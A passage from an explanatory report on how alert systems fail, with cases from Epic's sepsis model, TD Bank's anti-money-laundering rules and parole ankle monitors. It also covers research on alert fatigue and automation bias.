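| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First version, University of Michigan, 2018–19 | 33% | 12% |
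| Two county emergency departments | First version, 2023 | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second version, adjusted locally, four health systems, 2023–25 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Three hospitals near Boston | Second version, not adjusted locally, 2024 | 62% | 14.5% |

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) report the emergency-department figures in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. They also found that half of the correct alerts gave no advance warning. The Boston figures come from a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The studies define sepsis differently and cover different patients, so small differences between the rows mean little.

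The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues compares the two versions more fairly because both scored the same patients. With each set to catch 60 per cent of cases, the first version had a precision of 7 to 14 per cent and the second 13 to 26 per cent. The second version was better at every site and every threshold. It still missed four in ten of the cases it could score, and a hospital would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

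### Averages that hide a problem

A composite score can hide a serious problem even when every measure in it is accurate. Suppose a software supplier scores a customer at 90 on every component of a health score and treats any total of 75 or more as green. A component weighted at 15 per cent then drops from 90 to 20, perhaps because the customer's main project has failed. The total falls by 0.15 × 70 = 10.5 points, from 90 to 79.5, so the customer stays green.

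Even if that component fell to zero, the total would be 76.5. From this starting point, a component can turn the customer yellow by itself only if its weight is more than about 17 per cent. In GitLab's health score, support and engagement together make up 15 per cent. A customer that stopped coming to meetings and had the worst possible support record could therefore remain green, unless its manager noticed and turned the whole score red.

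A rise in one measure can hide even more of a fall in another. If product usage has a weight of 50 per cent and rises from 90 to 100 at the same time, the total in the example is 84.5. Usage might rise for a bad reason, such as a customer exporting its data before it leaves.

Averaging over time also delays the warning. Suppose usage is scored on a 30-day average and makes up 50 per cent of the total score. If the customer stops using the product, the usage score falls only from 90 to 69 in the first seven days, and the total is again 79.5. The customer stays green until the eleventh day.

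An organisation can guard against this with a separate alert for any component that falls below a set minimum, whatever the total. Like any added rule, this produces more false alerts.

Applying one threshold to unlike activities or clients has a similar effect. At TD Bank, an employee complained that suspicious Zelle payments got "lost in the much bigger $ wire category". According to the US Department of Justice, the bank also applied the same dollar thresholds to a sole trader as to a Fortune 500 company. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the large company's routine transactions could miss transactions that are extraordinary for the sole trader.

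The sepsis model shows the same pattern with age. Tuttle and colleagues found that, at a single threshold of 25, it caught 67 per cent of cases among patients over 69 but only 35 per cent among those under 34. The second figure is uncertain because the younger group had just 54 cases, but the difference can't be seen from the overall sensitivity of 62 per cent.

### Settings that no longer fit

A threshold that once suited an organisation's clients can become wrong even if nobody changes it. Data scientists call this drift. If ordinary deposits grow by 3 per cent a year, a fixed dollar threshold is about 21 per cent lower relative to those deposits after eight years, and it flags more innocent customers. Meanwhile, criminals may switch to smaller payments or a new app that the old rules do not cover. False alerts and missed cases can then rise together, although a manager might expect one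 to fall as the other rises.

The US Department of Justice alleges that TD Bank added no new monitoring rules and made no substantive changes to the settings of its existing ones from at least 2014 until late 2022, although its business grew and changed. A consultant reported in 2019 that "outdated parameters" were generating so many alerts that staff had less time for high-risk customers and transactions.

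The bank also kept a regularly updated list of high-risk countries, but its rules used a shorter list last updated in 2013. The shorter list omitted the Dominican Republic and Jamaica until at least December 2023, even though employees had repeatedly identified suspicious cash-machine activity involving such countries.

In below-the-line testing, staff review cases just under a threshold to check for real problems, which can show that the threshold no longer fits. In February 2018, another US bank settled charges that rested partly on its decision to stop this testing. Prosecutors do not name the bank, but the description matches U.S. Bank. A senior TD Bank executive told an oversight committee that TD, by contrast, did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold. But TD had effectively stopped this testing by the beginning of 2018 because of competing priorities and limited resources. From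 2018 to 2022, it tested the threshold of only one of its roughly 40 rules.

Budget limits explain much of this neglect. The bank expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, and it spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 per cent. It made few changes to its rules, and almost all of them reduced the number of alerts. It also removed at least nine rules. For the country rules, executives approved only threshold changes that would have no effect or would reduce false positives, so a test that revealed missed cases could not have led to a lower threshold.

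A setting that works in one place can also fail in another. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, catching 60 per cent of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan but 37 at Emory. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommends starting with 25 and leaves the final choice to each hospital. At 25, Michigan would have missed more than 40 per cent of the cases the model could score.

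Drift may have contributed to the poor results of 2021. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version of its model on patients seen at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The Michigan patients were seen several years later and in a different place. Time, location and the poor choice of proxy could each have lowered the model's accuracy, and the study cannot separate their effects.

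### When staff report what the software missed

People often notice clients the software has not flagged, but their reports help only if somebody acts on them. TD Bank's branch employees could send the bank's investigators an internal report called an unusual transaction referral. One employee wrote in September 2020 that a customer in David's network was depositing a lot of cash every day. Another reported feeling uncomfortable handling "highly suspicious" deposits.

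A small team processed these reports by hand and often fell behind. According to the US Department of Justice, the team tried to reduce the number of reports, particularly on customers who had already generated alerts. In August 2020 a manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop reporting particular customers unless their unusual activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. The procedure broke the bank's policy. Several branches received the instruction about David's network, and some employees took it to mean that the bank had accepted the risk.

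The instruction treated a further report as a duplicate, even though a report that the same customer is still depositing suspicious cash is evidence that the earlier response did not work. Staff referrals and automated alerts eventually led the bank to file suspicious activity reports on the network, but those filings left out David and covered only about 70 per cent of the network's suspicious activity.

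The bank failed to act on other internal warnings. Throughout 2020 an executive received regular reports that identified the network's purchases of bank cheques as extreme. She did not read them carefully because she assumed colleagues were receiving them too, but she was the only recipient. In 2019 a team of analysts described how another group of customers was moving money to Colombia through cash machines, and recommended countermeasures. The bank adopted none of them over the next 18 months. Withdrawals in Colombia from the bank's accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

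Hospitals run a similar risk when they mute repeated alerts to reduce interruptions, because a patient can then deteriorate without a new warning. Tuttle and colleagues simulated a system that stays silent for eight hours after each sepsis alert. On the ranking measure, the model's accuracy across individual predictions fell from 62 per cent to 53. The researchers suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, and the muting that follows blocks the correct one.

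### Whether people miss fewer cases than software

Defenders of automated monitoring can reply that people miss cases without it too. The Michigan study of the first sepsis model allows a rough comparison. Healthcare Innovation reports that about 60 per cent of the 1,709 patients the model missed, or roughly 1,000, still received antibiotics in time (before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards). Of the 843 patients the model caught, 183 did not receive them in time.

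| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Model gave no alert | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

Clinicians treated about 66 per cent of the patients in time, while the model flagged 33 per cent. But the model also flagged about a fifth of the patients whom clinicians treated late. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic stressed this in its reply, saying the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

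Both sides therefore rely on the same 183 patients but disagree about whether finding them is worth the effort. The hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one, and the study cannot show that an alert would have led to earlier treatment. About 684 patients received neither an alert nor timely antibiotics.

The second version is better than the first at flagging problems before clinicians act. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, its accuracy on the ranking measure fell only slightly, to 80–90 per cent, when the researchers used only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the health system.

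Software also did better than clinicians in some studies of children. *A novel digital health approach to improving global pediatric sepsis care* tested a wearable monitor in Bangladesh. A model caught 83 per cent of advanced sepsis cases, while clinicians caught 76 per cent with the same rate of false positives. The model also made its first diagnosis about two hours earlier on average.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* reports that alerts caught 64 of 220 sepsis cases, while recorded clinical suspicion caught 12. But only 64 of the 659 alerts were correct (about 10 per cent), compared with 12 of the 35 recorded suspicions (34 per cent). The paper calls these percentages sensitivity, but its counts show that they are precision. Doctors may also have suspected sepsis more often than they wrote it down.

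These results suggest using people and software together. *When Fever Hides Fire*, a 2026 review of sepsis detection in children, describes a study in which adding clinicians' assessments to electronic screening raised sensitivity from 86.7 to 90 per cent and precision from about 3 to 42 per cent. The clinicians helped far more by dismissing false alerts than by finding extra cases. In another study in the review, about a quarter of cases of shock with low blood pressure occurred without any alert, so hospitals still need a way to notice patients the software has not flagged.

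All of these comparisons can miss cases that everyone overlooked. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, for instance, counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians eventually ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis neither the model nor the staff suspected would count as not having it, which would make both look more accurate than they were.

Banking has no comparable test of people against software. TD Bank's branch staff recognised David's network as suspicious and sent two referrals about the jewellery network, whose main deposit account triggered no automated alert. However, staff also failed to report many of David's deposits, and five employees helped launder $39 million to Colombia. The case shows that people can catch what a badly maintained system misses, but not that they would do so reliably across more than 10 million customers.

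## What large numbers of false alerts do to the people who review them

Reviewers who receive mostly false alerts can miss the real ones for three reasons. They may have too little time to check each alert. They may have learned that alerts are usually wrong, and so respond to fewer or respond more slowly. And people are worse at finding something they rarely see, even when they are trying. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows exposure to many alerts, most of them false. It can involve all three problems, which have different remedies. Hiring more staff relieves a shortage of time but does little about distrust if the alerts remain inaccurate.

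### Too little time for each alert

The shortage of time is clear in the electronic monitoring of people on parole, probation or bail. An ankle bracelet sends an alert if the wearer leaves home without permission, enters a forbidden area or tampers with the strap, but also if the battery runs low or the satellight signal drops. *AP Impact*, an Associated Press investigation (Caruso and Riccardi, 2013), collected figures from 21 American agencies, which logged 256,408 alerts on 26,343 people in April 2013, or nearly ten per person. Delaware's 31 field officers handled 514 alerts a day, about 17 each. At ten minutes per alert, that would take each officer nearly three hours a day.

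Some alerts then get no proper review. In Tennessee, auditors found that officers had failed to clear or confirm 80 per cent of the 11,347 alerts generated by 68 people on GPS monitors over ten months. Officers also routinely skipped other tasks, such as checking that sex offenders were attending compulsory counselling. As a result, people whom the state had put on monitors because they needed extra supervision were supervised less. The officers had an average of 40 cases each, against a recommended 25, and budget cuts had closed a centre that had screened alerts around the clock.

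An organisation can measure this shortage of time separately from other kinds of fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of research on computer-security alerts. It distinguishes the share of alerts left undecided from the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A large share of undecided alerts suggests that staff lack time. Falling accuracy on the alerts they do review suggests tiredness or distrust, but the survey's evidence for such a fall is mainly analysts' own impressions.

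### How people learn to distrust alerts

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students responded to a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that were true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest responded either to all the alarms or to none.

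Probability matching is a poor strategy if true and false alerts look alike. Suppose 25 of 100 alerts are real. Someone who answers 25 at random will find about 6 of the real problems and miss about 19. Every alert is equally likely to be real, so under the threshold rule either all are worth answering or none are. If only 5 per cent of alerts were real, a reviewer who matched that rate would miss 95 per cent of the real problems. Client reviewers can do better when the details of an alert suggest whether it is real. Many must also record a decision on every alert, so distrust may lead them to check alerts hastily rather than ignore them.

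False alarms can also change what people do when no alarm sounds. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, a failure that happened in 40 of the 80 test trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

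| Alarm | Average time to respond to a failure | Time to respond after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | not applicable |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds |
| Many misses | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

Students who got many false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students whose alarm was never wrong, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They were even slower than students with no alarm. They still agreed with 35 per cent of the false alarms.

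Their reliance fell as well as their compliance. Silence was always correct for this group, so they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But their average joystick error before any alarm was 243, compared with 131 or less for the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. One explanation the researchers offer is that false alarms damage trust in the whole system more than misses do, because people notice a false alarm at once but can overlook a miss.

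The experiment was small, with about eight students in each group, and differs from client work in two ways. More than half of the alarms in the false-alarm group were correct, a far higher share than in a bank's queue. Students also saw after each trial whether they had been right, whereas a bank analyst who dismisses an alert may never find out. Relying less on an alarm isn't always harmful. The students wasted their extra checks because the alarm missed nothing, but staff who check unflagged clients may find problems that a less sensitive system has missed.

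### Why people miss rare problems

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent of the images did, people missed 30 per cent and decided much faster that an image contained no tool. Cox (2026), in the conference abstract *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the usual explanation that people who rarely see a target want stronger evidence before they report one and give up the search sooner.

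People can miss a far larger share of targets when the targets are even rarer. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Their data came from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

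Some of these misses are slips that people can correct. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people who rarely saw a target got used to answering quickly, but caught many of their mistakes when they could change their last answer. Reviewers might likewise benefit from an easy way to reopen an alert they have just closed.

None of these experiments used client records, and reading a file is different from searching an image. Problems are also more common among alerts than among all clients. In the earlier example of 10,000 clients, 1 per cent had a problem, but 14 per cent of the alerts at the looser threshold were correct. Large US banks file about 4 reports per 100 alerts, so their analysts see reportable activity more often than Wolfe and colleagues' participants saw a tool in the harder condition. In computer security, the share of alerts that are real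 can be much lower. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements at one large site where about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. An analyst there who reviewed 100 alerts a day would see a real one about every 100 days.

### Alert fatigue in clinics and hospitals

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested explanations of alert fatigue using nearly 1.6 million alerts. The alerts went to 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and the rest warned of drug interactions or allergies. The median clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

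For each additional reminder they received per visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept any one of them. They were a further 10 per cent less likely to do so for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits a year made no clear difference. This is evidence against general busyness as the cause, but the researchers could not measure time pressure during a visit.

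If extra reminders cause the whole 30 per cent fall, adding more can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. A clinician who gets four reminders per visit instead of three would accept each at 70 per cent of the previous rate, and so would accept 2.8 reminders for every 3 accepted before. The median clinician in the study already received 3.2 reminders per visit. But the study compared clinicians with one another and did not vary the number of reminders experimentally, so acceptance may have been lower because the extra reminders were less useful.

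Ancker and colleagues also tested whether responses to a new alert declined over time. Responses peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in late in the season had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the matter, and in an earlier trial they cite, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

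Research published in 2026 finds that alerts often burden hospital staff, but it provides weaker evidence that more alerts cause staff to become less vigilant. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, covers 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have indicated a patient's decline, and in some cases disabled them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, another review, describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who got fewer than 10. The nurses who got more alerts may have differed in other ways, and the nurses rated their own vigilance.

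The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record for another purpose. One participant reported no fatigue, because the alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them.

### When ignoring an alert is sound judgement

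A high override rate is weak evidence of fatigue, since a reviewer who rejects a bad alert is doing the job properly. Clinicians override between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts, according to an earlier review that Ancker and colleagues cite, and many of these overrides rest on information the software doesn't have. A doctor may know, for instance, that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without harm. It is also reasonable to ignore an alert that is too unlikely to be right to be worth checking.

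A high acceptance rate does not show good judgement either. In the same study, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, but nobody checked which group was right more often. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely, or defer to the software because they have less training in pharmacology.

To tell judgement from fatigue, an organisation has to find out whether people reject correct alerts, and whether they do so more often when they receive many. One older study did this for drug warnings. Experts reviewed patients' charts to identify inappropriate overrides, and the only factor linked to them was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. Many overrides may therefore be sound, but less important alerts can still lead a clinician to reject one that matters. The objection does not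 apply to alerts that officers left unresolved, as they did with most of those in the Tennessee audit.

### The Colorado parole case

Colorado released Evan Ebel from prison on 28 January 2013 and put him on its most intensive level of parole, with an ankle bracelet and daily phone calls. Associated Press' *Colorado Suspect Slipped Ankle Monitoring Bracelet* gives the sequence of events that March:

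- **14 March:** The monitoring company sent a tamper alert at 1.54 pm. That night, officials left Ebel a message telling him to come in two days later for a repair.
- **15 March:** Ebel missed his daily call for the first time.
- **16 March:** He missed the repair appointment, which officials did not record until the next day.
- **17 March:** Someone shot and killed Nathan Leon, who was delivering pizzas.
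- **18 March:** Officers contacted Ebel's father, who feared that his son had fled.
- **19 March:** Officers searched Ebel's apartment and concluded that he had gone. Hours later, someone shot and killed Tom Clements, the head of the state's prisons, at his front door.
- **20 March:** The state issued a warrant for Ebel's arrest.

Ebel died after a shootout with police in Texas on 21 March. Investigators named him as the only suspect in Clements' death and a suspect in Leon's.

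Colorado's parole officers received many alerts, but few were tamper alerts like this one. Corrections department documents reported by the Durango Herald show 89,000 alerts in six months, of which about 600, or about 100 a month, concerned tampering. The Associated Press had earlier reported 817 tamper warnings a month, but the lower figure fits better with the average of three a day that a department spokeswoman gave in The Gazette's *DOC changes parole policy in wake of Clements killing*. Across the state's 212 parole officers, three a day is about one per officer every ten weeks. The department could probably have followed up tamper alerts quickly if it had prioritized them, even though officers were supervising an average of 35 high-risk parolees instead of the recommended 20.

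According to KRDO's report, the parole director, Tim Hand, said officers expected Ebel to call after the alert went off because he had a job and a home, attended treatment and passed his urine tests. That explanation has little to do with fatigue. Ebel's good record was a reason to doubt the alert at first, but a much weaker one after he missed his call the next day.

A review by the National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency, found that Colorado had few guidelines for responding to alerts. It recommended setting priorities and time limits, as Associated Press' *Study: Colorado Needs Clear Rules For Parolee Alerts* reports. Westword's *Prison system needs improved monitoring, "change of culture," new chief says* adds that officers lacked enough training to tell serious alerts from minor ones. This lack of training is more dangerous when there are many harmless alerts, but the review's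 findings suggest that the problem was missing rules more than worn-out staff.

In April 2013 the Colorado Department of Corrections began requiring officers to respond to tamper alerts within two hours, and to go to the parolee's home within that time if they could not make contact. It expected the change to require overtime pay. The department later listed a unit for catching fugitives and a guide to escalating tamper alerts among its achievements. It also commissioned the National Center for State Courts' *Colorado Community Parole Officer Time and Workload Assessment Study* (2014) to work out how many parole officers it needed. Clements' successor, Rick Raemisch, said the recommended steps might have prevented the death "if they had found him that first day".

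### Grouping, ranking and suppressing alerts

Grouping puts all the alerts on one client into a single case. A reviewer then opens the client's file once and can see signs that are more informative together than separately. Once officials recorded Ebel's missed appointment on 17 March, a grouped case would have shown it alongside the tamper alert and the missed call. But if a case contains 30 low-battery warnings and one tamper alert, a reviewer may close them all together. Grouping works best if the case shows its most serious alert first and reopens when a new kind of alert arrives.

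Ranking leaves every alert in the queue but changes the order. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tests a form of ranking in which security teams combine weak signals about the same computer or user. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one machine in a day could mean an attack. The researchers scored alerts on five clues: how severe the rule was, how many alerts came close together, how varied they were, how rare that type of alert was, and whether it recurred at irregular intervals.

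Across eight sets of alerts from one company's network and four test networks, the combined score ranked a real alert above a false one 92 per cent of the time on average. Severity alone did so 72 per cent of the time, and the best single clue 87 per cent. The score therefore ordered alerts well, but these results don't show whether analysts working from it felt less fatigue or caught more attacks. Ndichu and colleagues find the same gap across their field, where only a small share of the 87 core studies they reviewed tested a system in real operations.

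Security teams and client managers both work through long queues of mostly false alerts, and both can combine signals about one machine or one client. But a cyberattack often triggers several different rules within hours, while a customer's finances or a family's situation may worsen over months. A false alert about a computer mainly wastes staff time, whereas one about a client can lead to an intrusive call or a closed account.

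Clues that work in one setting may not work in another. In Orange County, Florida, Bessman Okafor broke his curfew 53 times in one month while awaiting trial. Counting his alerts would have moved him up the queue, but treating common alerts as less risky would have moved each of his alerts down. Ebel's tamper alert was severe and rare, but it had no other alerts around it on the first day. Regular daily cash deposits, like those of David's network at TD Bank, could look harmless to a system that treats only irregular activity as risky. An organisation would have to test each clue on its own past cases before using it to rank clients.

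If staff always stop after the top 100 alerts, even a good ranking in effect suppresses the rest.

Suppressing alerts saves the most time but can also hide the most, because nobody sees them. Federal probation officers in Syracuse, New York, asked their monitoring company to contact them only about alerts that lasted more than five minutes. According to Caruso and Riccardi, officers then missed 46 alerts on David Renz in nine weeks, including the one triggered when he removed his bracelet. He went on to rape a child and kill her mother. The filter was only one of the failures, as a later review found that officers had usually taken no action on his tamper alerts.

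Orange County switched off all immediate notifications except those for attempts to remove a bracelet, so nobody acted on Okafor's curfew violations. Prosecutors accused him of shooting three people, one of whom died, during one of these violations, and he pleaded not guilty. The county had kept the tamper alerts that Colorado was slow to follow up, but a person can be dangerous without tampering with the bracelet. Its officers were also off duty after 9 pm, so notifications alone might not have brought a response.

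Suppressing repeats is safer in some cases than in others. In Ancker and colleagues' data, repeats made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and a third of the drug alerts. The table shows how often clinicians accepted a repeat, grouped by how they had responded to the first alert.

| Type of alert | Repeats accepted after overriding the first | Repeats accepted after accepting the first |
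|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 12.1% | 48.1% |
| Drug alert | 0.1% | 41.6% |

Hiding drug alerts that a clinician had already overridden for the same patient would have removed only about one accepted alert per 1,000 hidden. Hiding every repeated alert, overridden or not, would have removed many that clinicians acted on. However, suppression makes a mistaken override permanent, and even if the override was right, the patient's condition can change later. A suppressed alert should therefore return after a set time or when the client's circumstances change.

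Removing irrelevant alerts can help, but perhaps only a little. In one hospital study that Ancker and colleagues cite, it reduced pharmacists' override rate from 93 to 86 per cent. Hospitals have also tried separating alerts into tiers, asking clinicians to justify overriding a serious alert, and using software that learns which alerts each clinician ignores. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* finds support for these measures only in single-site studies. Software that learns from ignored alerts may hide correct alerts that a clinician has wrongly learned to distrust.

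## What happens to clients who are not flagged

An alert system also affects clients who never trigger an alert. Staff have limited hours, so time spent on alerts leaves less for unprompted calls, visits and file reviews. They may also start to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a client is well. If the software has missed a client's problem, staff then check that client less often and are less likely to notice the problem when they do.

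Some organisations give flagged clients more attention as a matter of policy. GitLab, for example, requires more frequent updates on red customers. Elsewhere, unflagged clients get less attention because staff run out of time, as when Tennessee officers skipped routine supervision while handling GPS alerts.

### How a growing queue reduces routine contact

A hypothetical manager has 100 clients and 80 hours a month to spend on them. Each alert takes two hours to review, follow up and record, and an unprompted call takes one hour, including preparation and notes. Every alert concerns a different client, and the manager deals with alerts first.

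| Alerts a month | Hours on alerts | Hours left for unprompted calls | Clients without an alert | Average time between unprompted calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 90 | 1.5 months |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 2 months |
| 30 | 60 | 20 | 70 | 3.5 months |
| 35 | 70 | 10 | 65 | 6.5 months |
| 40 | 80 | 0 | 60 | no calls |

For N clients, H hours, A alerts that take a hours each, and calls that take c hours each, the average time between calls in months is

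c × (N − A) / (H − a × A)

Each extra alert lengthens the gap between calls by more than the one before. Going from 10 alerts to 20 adds about two weeks, while going from 30 to 35 adds three months. A manager may therefore not notice the effect until routine contact has almost stopped. The manager could keep time for calls by spending one hour on each alert instead of two, which would free 30 hours at 30 alerts, but hasty reviews miss real problems.

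Less contact can also make the score less reliable. GitLab, for example, deletes a manager's opinion of a customer after 120 days. A manager with 35 alerts a month would speak to each unflagged customer only about every 6.5 months, so many of these opinions would expire. If GitLab spreads the missing weight over the other measures, as it does when usage data is missing, product usage would rise to two-thirds of the score for the customers staff know least.

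### Experiments on what people miss when the software is silent

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that measured omission errors directly. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always accurate.

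The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, and students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports these as rates of 41 per cent and 3 per cent. The students with the aid thought it was imperfect, estimating on average that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent.

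The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, because they did better on the 88 events that it announced correctly. An organisation that looked only at the total would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but would miss that students with the aid were over 13 times as likely as the others to miss an event it did not announce.

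In a second experiment by Skitka, warning students about the problem did not reduce their omission errors. The 144 students did the task with the aid, either alone or in pairs. Some received an explanation of automation bias and were told to check their instruments even when the aid gave no prompt. Others were told only to verify the aid's prompts, and half of all the students saw "Verify" on the screen with every prompt. The explanation reduced commission errors, but not omission errors. The other measures did not reduce omission errors either, and nor did working in pairs, although the second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve.

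Experienced professionals may make the same kind of error. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Twenty readers examined 60 cases with the software's marks, and another 19 examined the same cases without them. Half of the cases were cancers, and the researchers chose these so that the software had failed to mark the right area in two-thirds of them. The table shows how often readers recalled the patient for further tests.

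| Cancers | Number | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The readers with the software had all used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of cancers, and nobody told them that it would miss more this time. The software also put many false marks on healthy patients' films, so the absence of a mark could seem more informative than a mark. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching too soon when they saw no marks. Others may have noticed an abnormality but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

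The results for healthy patients are consistent with the second explanation. Among healthy patients whose films had no marks, readers with the software recalled 6 per cent and readers without it recalled 12 per cent. Readers with the software therefore seem to have wanted stronger evidence before recalling anyone whose film had no marks. This reduced false alarms but also led them to miss cancers.

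The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with the software also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, which suggests that the groups may have differed in other ways. Six of the cancers may have been impossible to see. If these are excluded, readers with the software recalled 33 per cent of unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54 per cent, but these figures are based on only five cancers. Cancer is also far rarer in real screening than in this experiment.

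### Why people check a reliable system less

Psychologists call it complacency when people check an automated system too little. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attribute it to how people divide their attention. It occurs mainly when people have several tasks at once and shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice does not prevent it.

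Some of this shift makes sense. In the earlier example of 10,000 clients, 20 of the 9,425 clients not flagged at the looser threshold had a problem. That is about 0.2 per cent, compared with 14 per cent of flagged clients, so a check on a flagged client is about 65 times as likely to find a problem. Under the cost rule, checking an unflagged client is worthwhile only if a missed problem does at least about 470 times as much harm as a wasted check.

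This reasoning fails if the software gets worse and staff keep trusting it as before. Suppose its sensitivity falls from 80 to 50 per cent while the number of false alerts stays the same. Missed problems rise from 20 to 50, but staff are unlikely to notice from their own experience. Even if every call revealed any problem the client had, a manager who made 100 unprompted calls would have an 81 per cent chance of finding no problems before the change and a 59 per cent chance after it. With only 20 calls, as in the row for 30 alerts in the time budget, the chances would be 96 and 90 per cent, so staff who check less also have less evidence of whether that is safe.

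Complacency also does more harm when an organisation relies on its staff to catch what the software misses. If staff would notice half of the 20 missed problems without a prompt, 10 would go unnoticed. If the lack of alerts reassures them and they notice only a fifth, 16 would go unnoticed. The harm is greater if problems worsen before anyone finds them, or if the missed clients are mostly of one type, like the younger sepsis patients whose cases Epic's model often missed.

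### Whether staff lose the skill to notice problems

People who rely on software for a long time might become worse at doing the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

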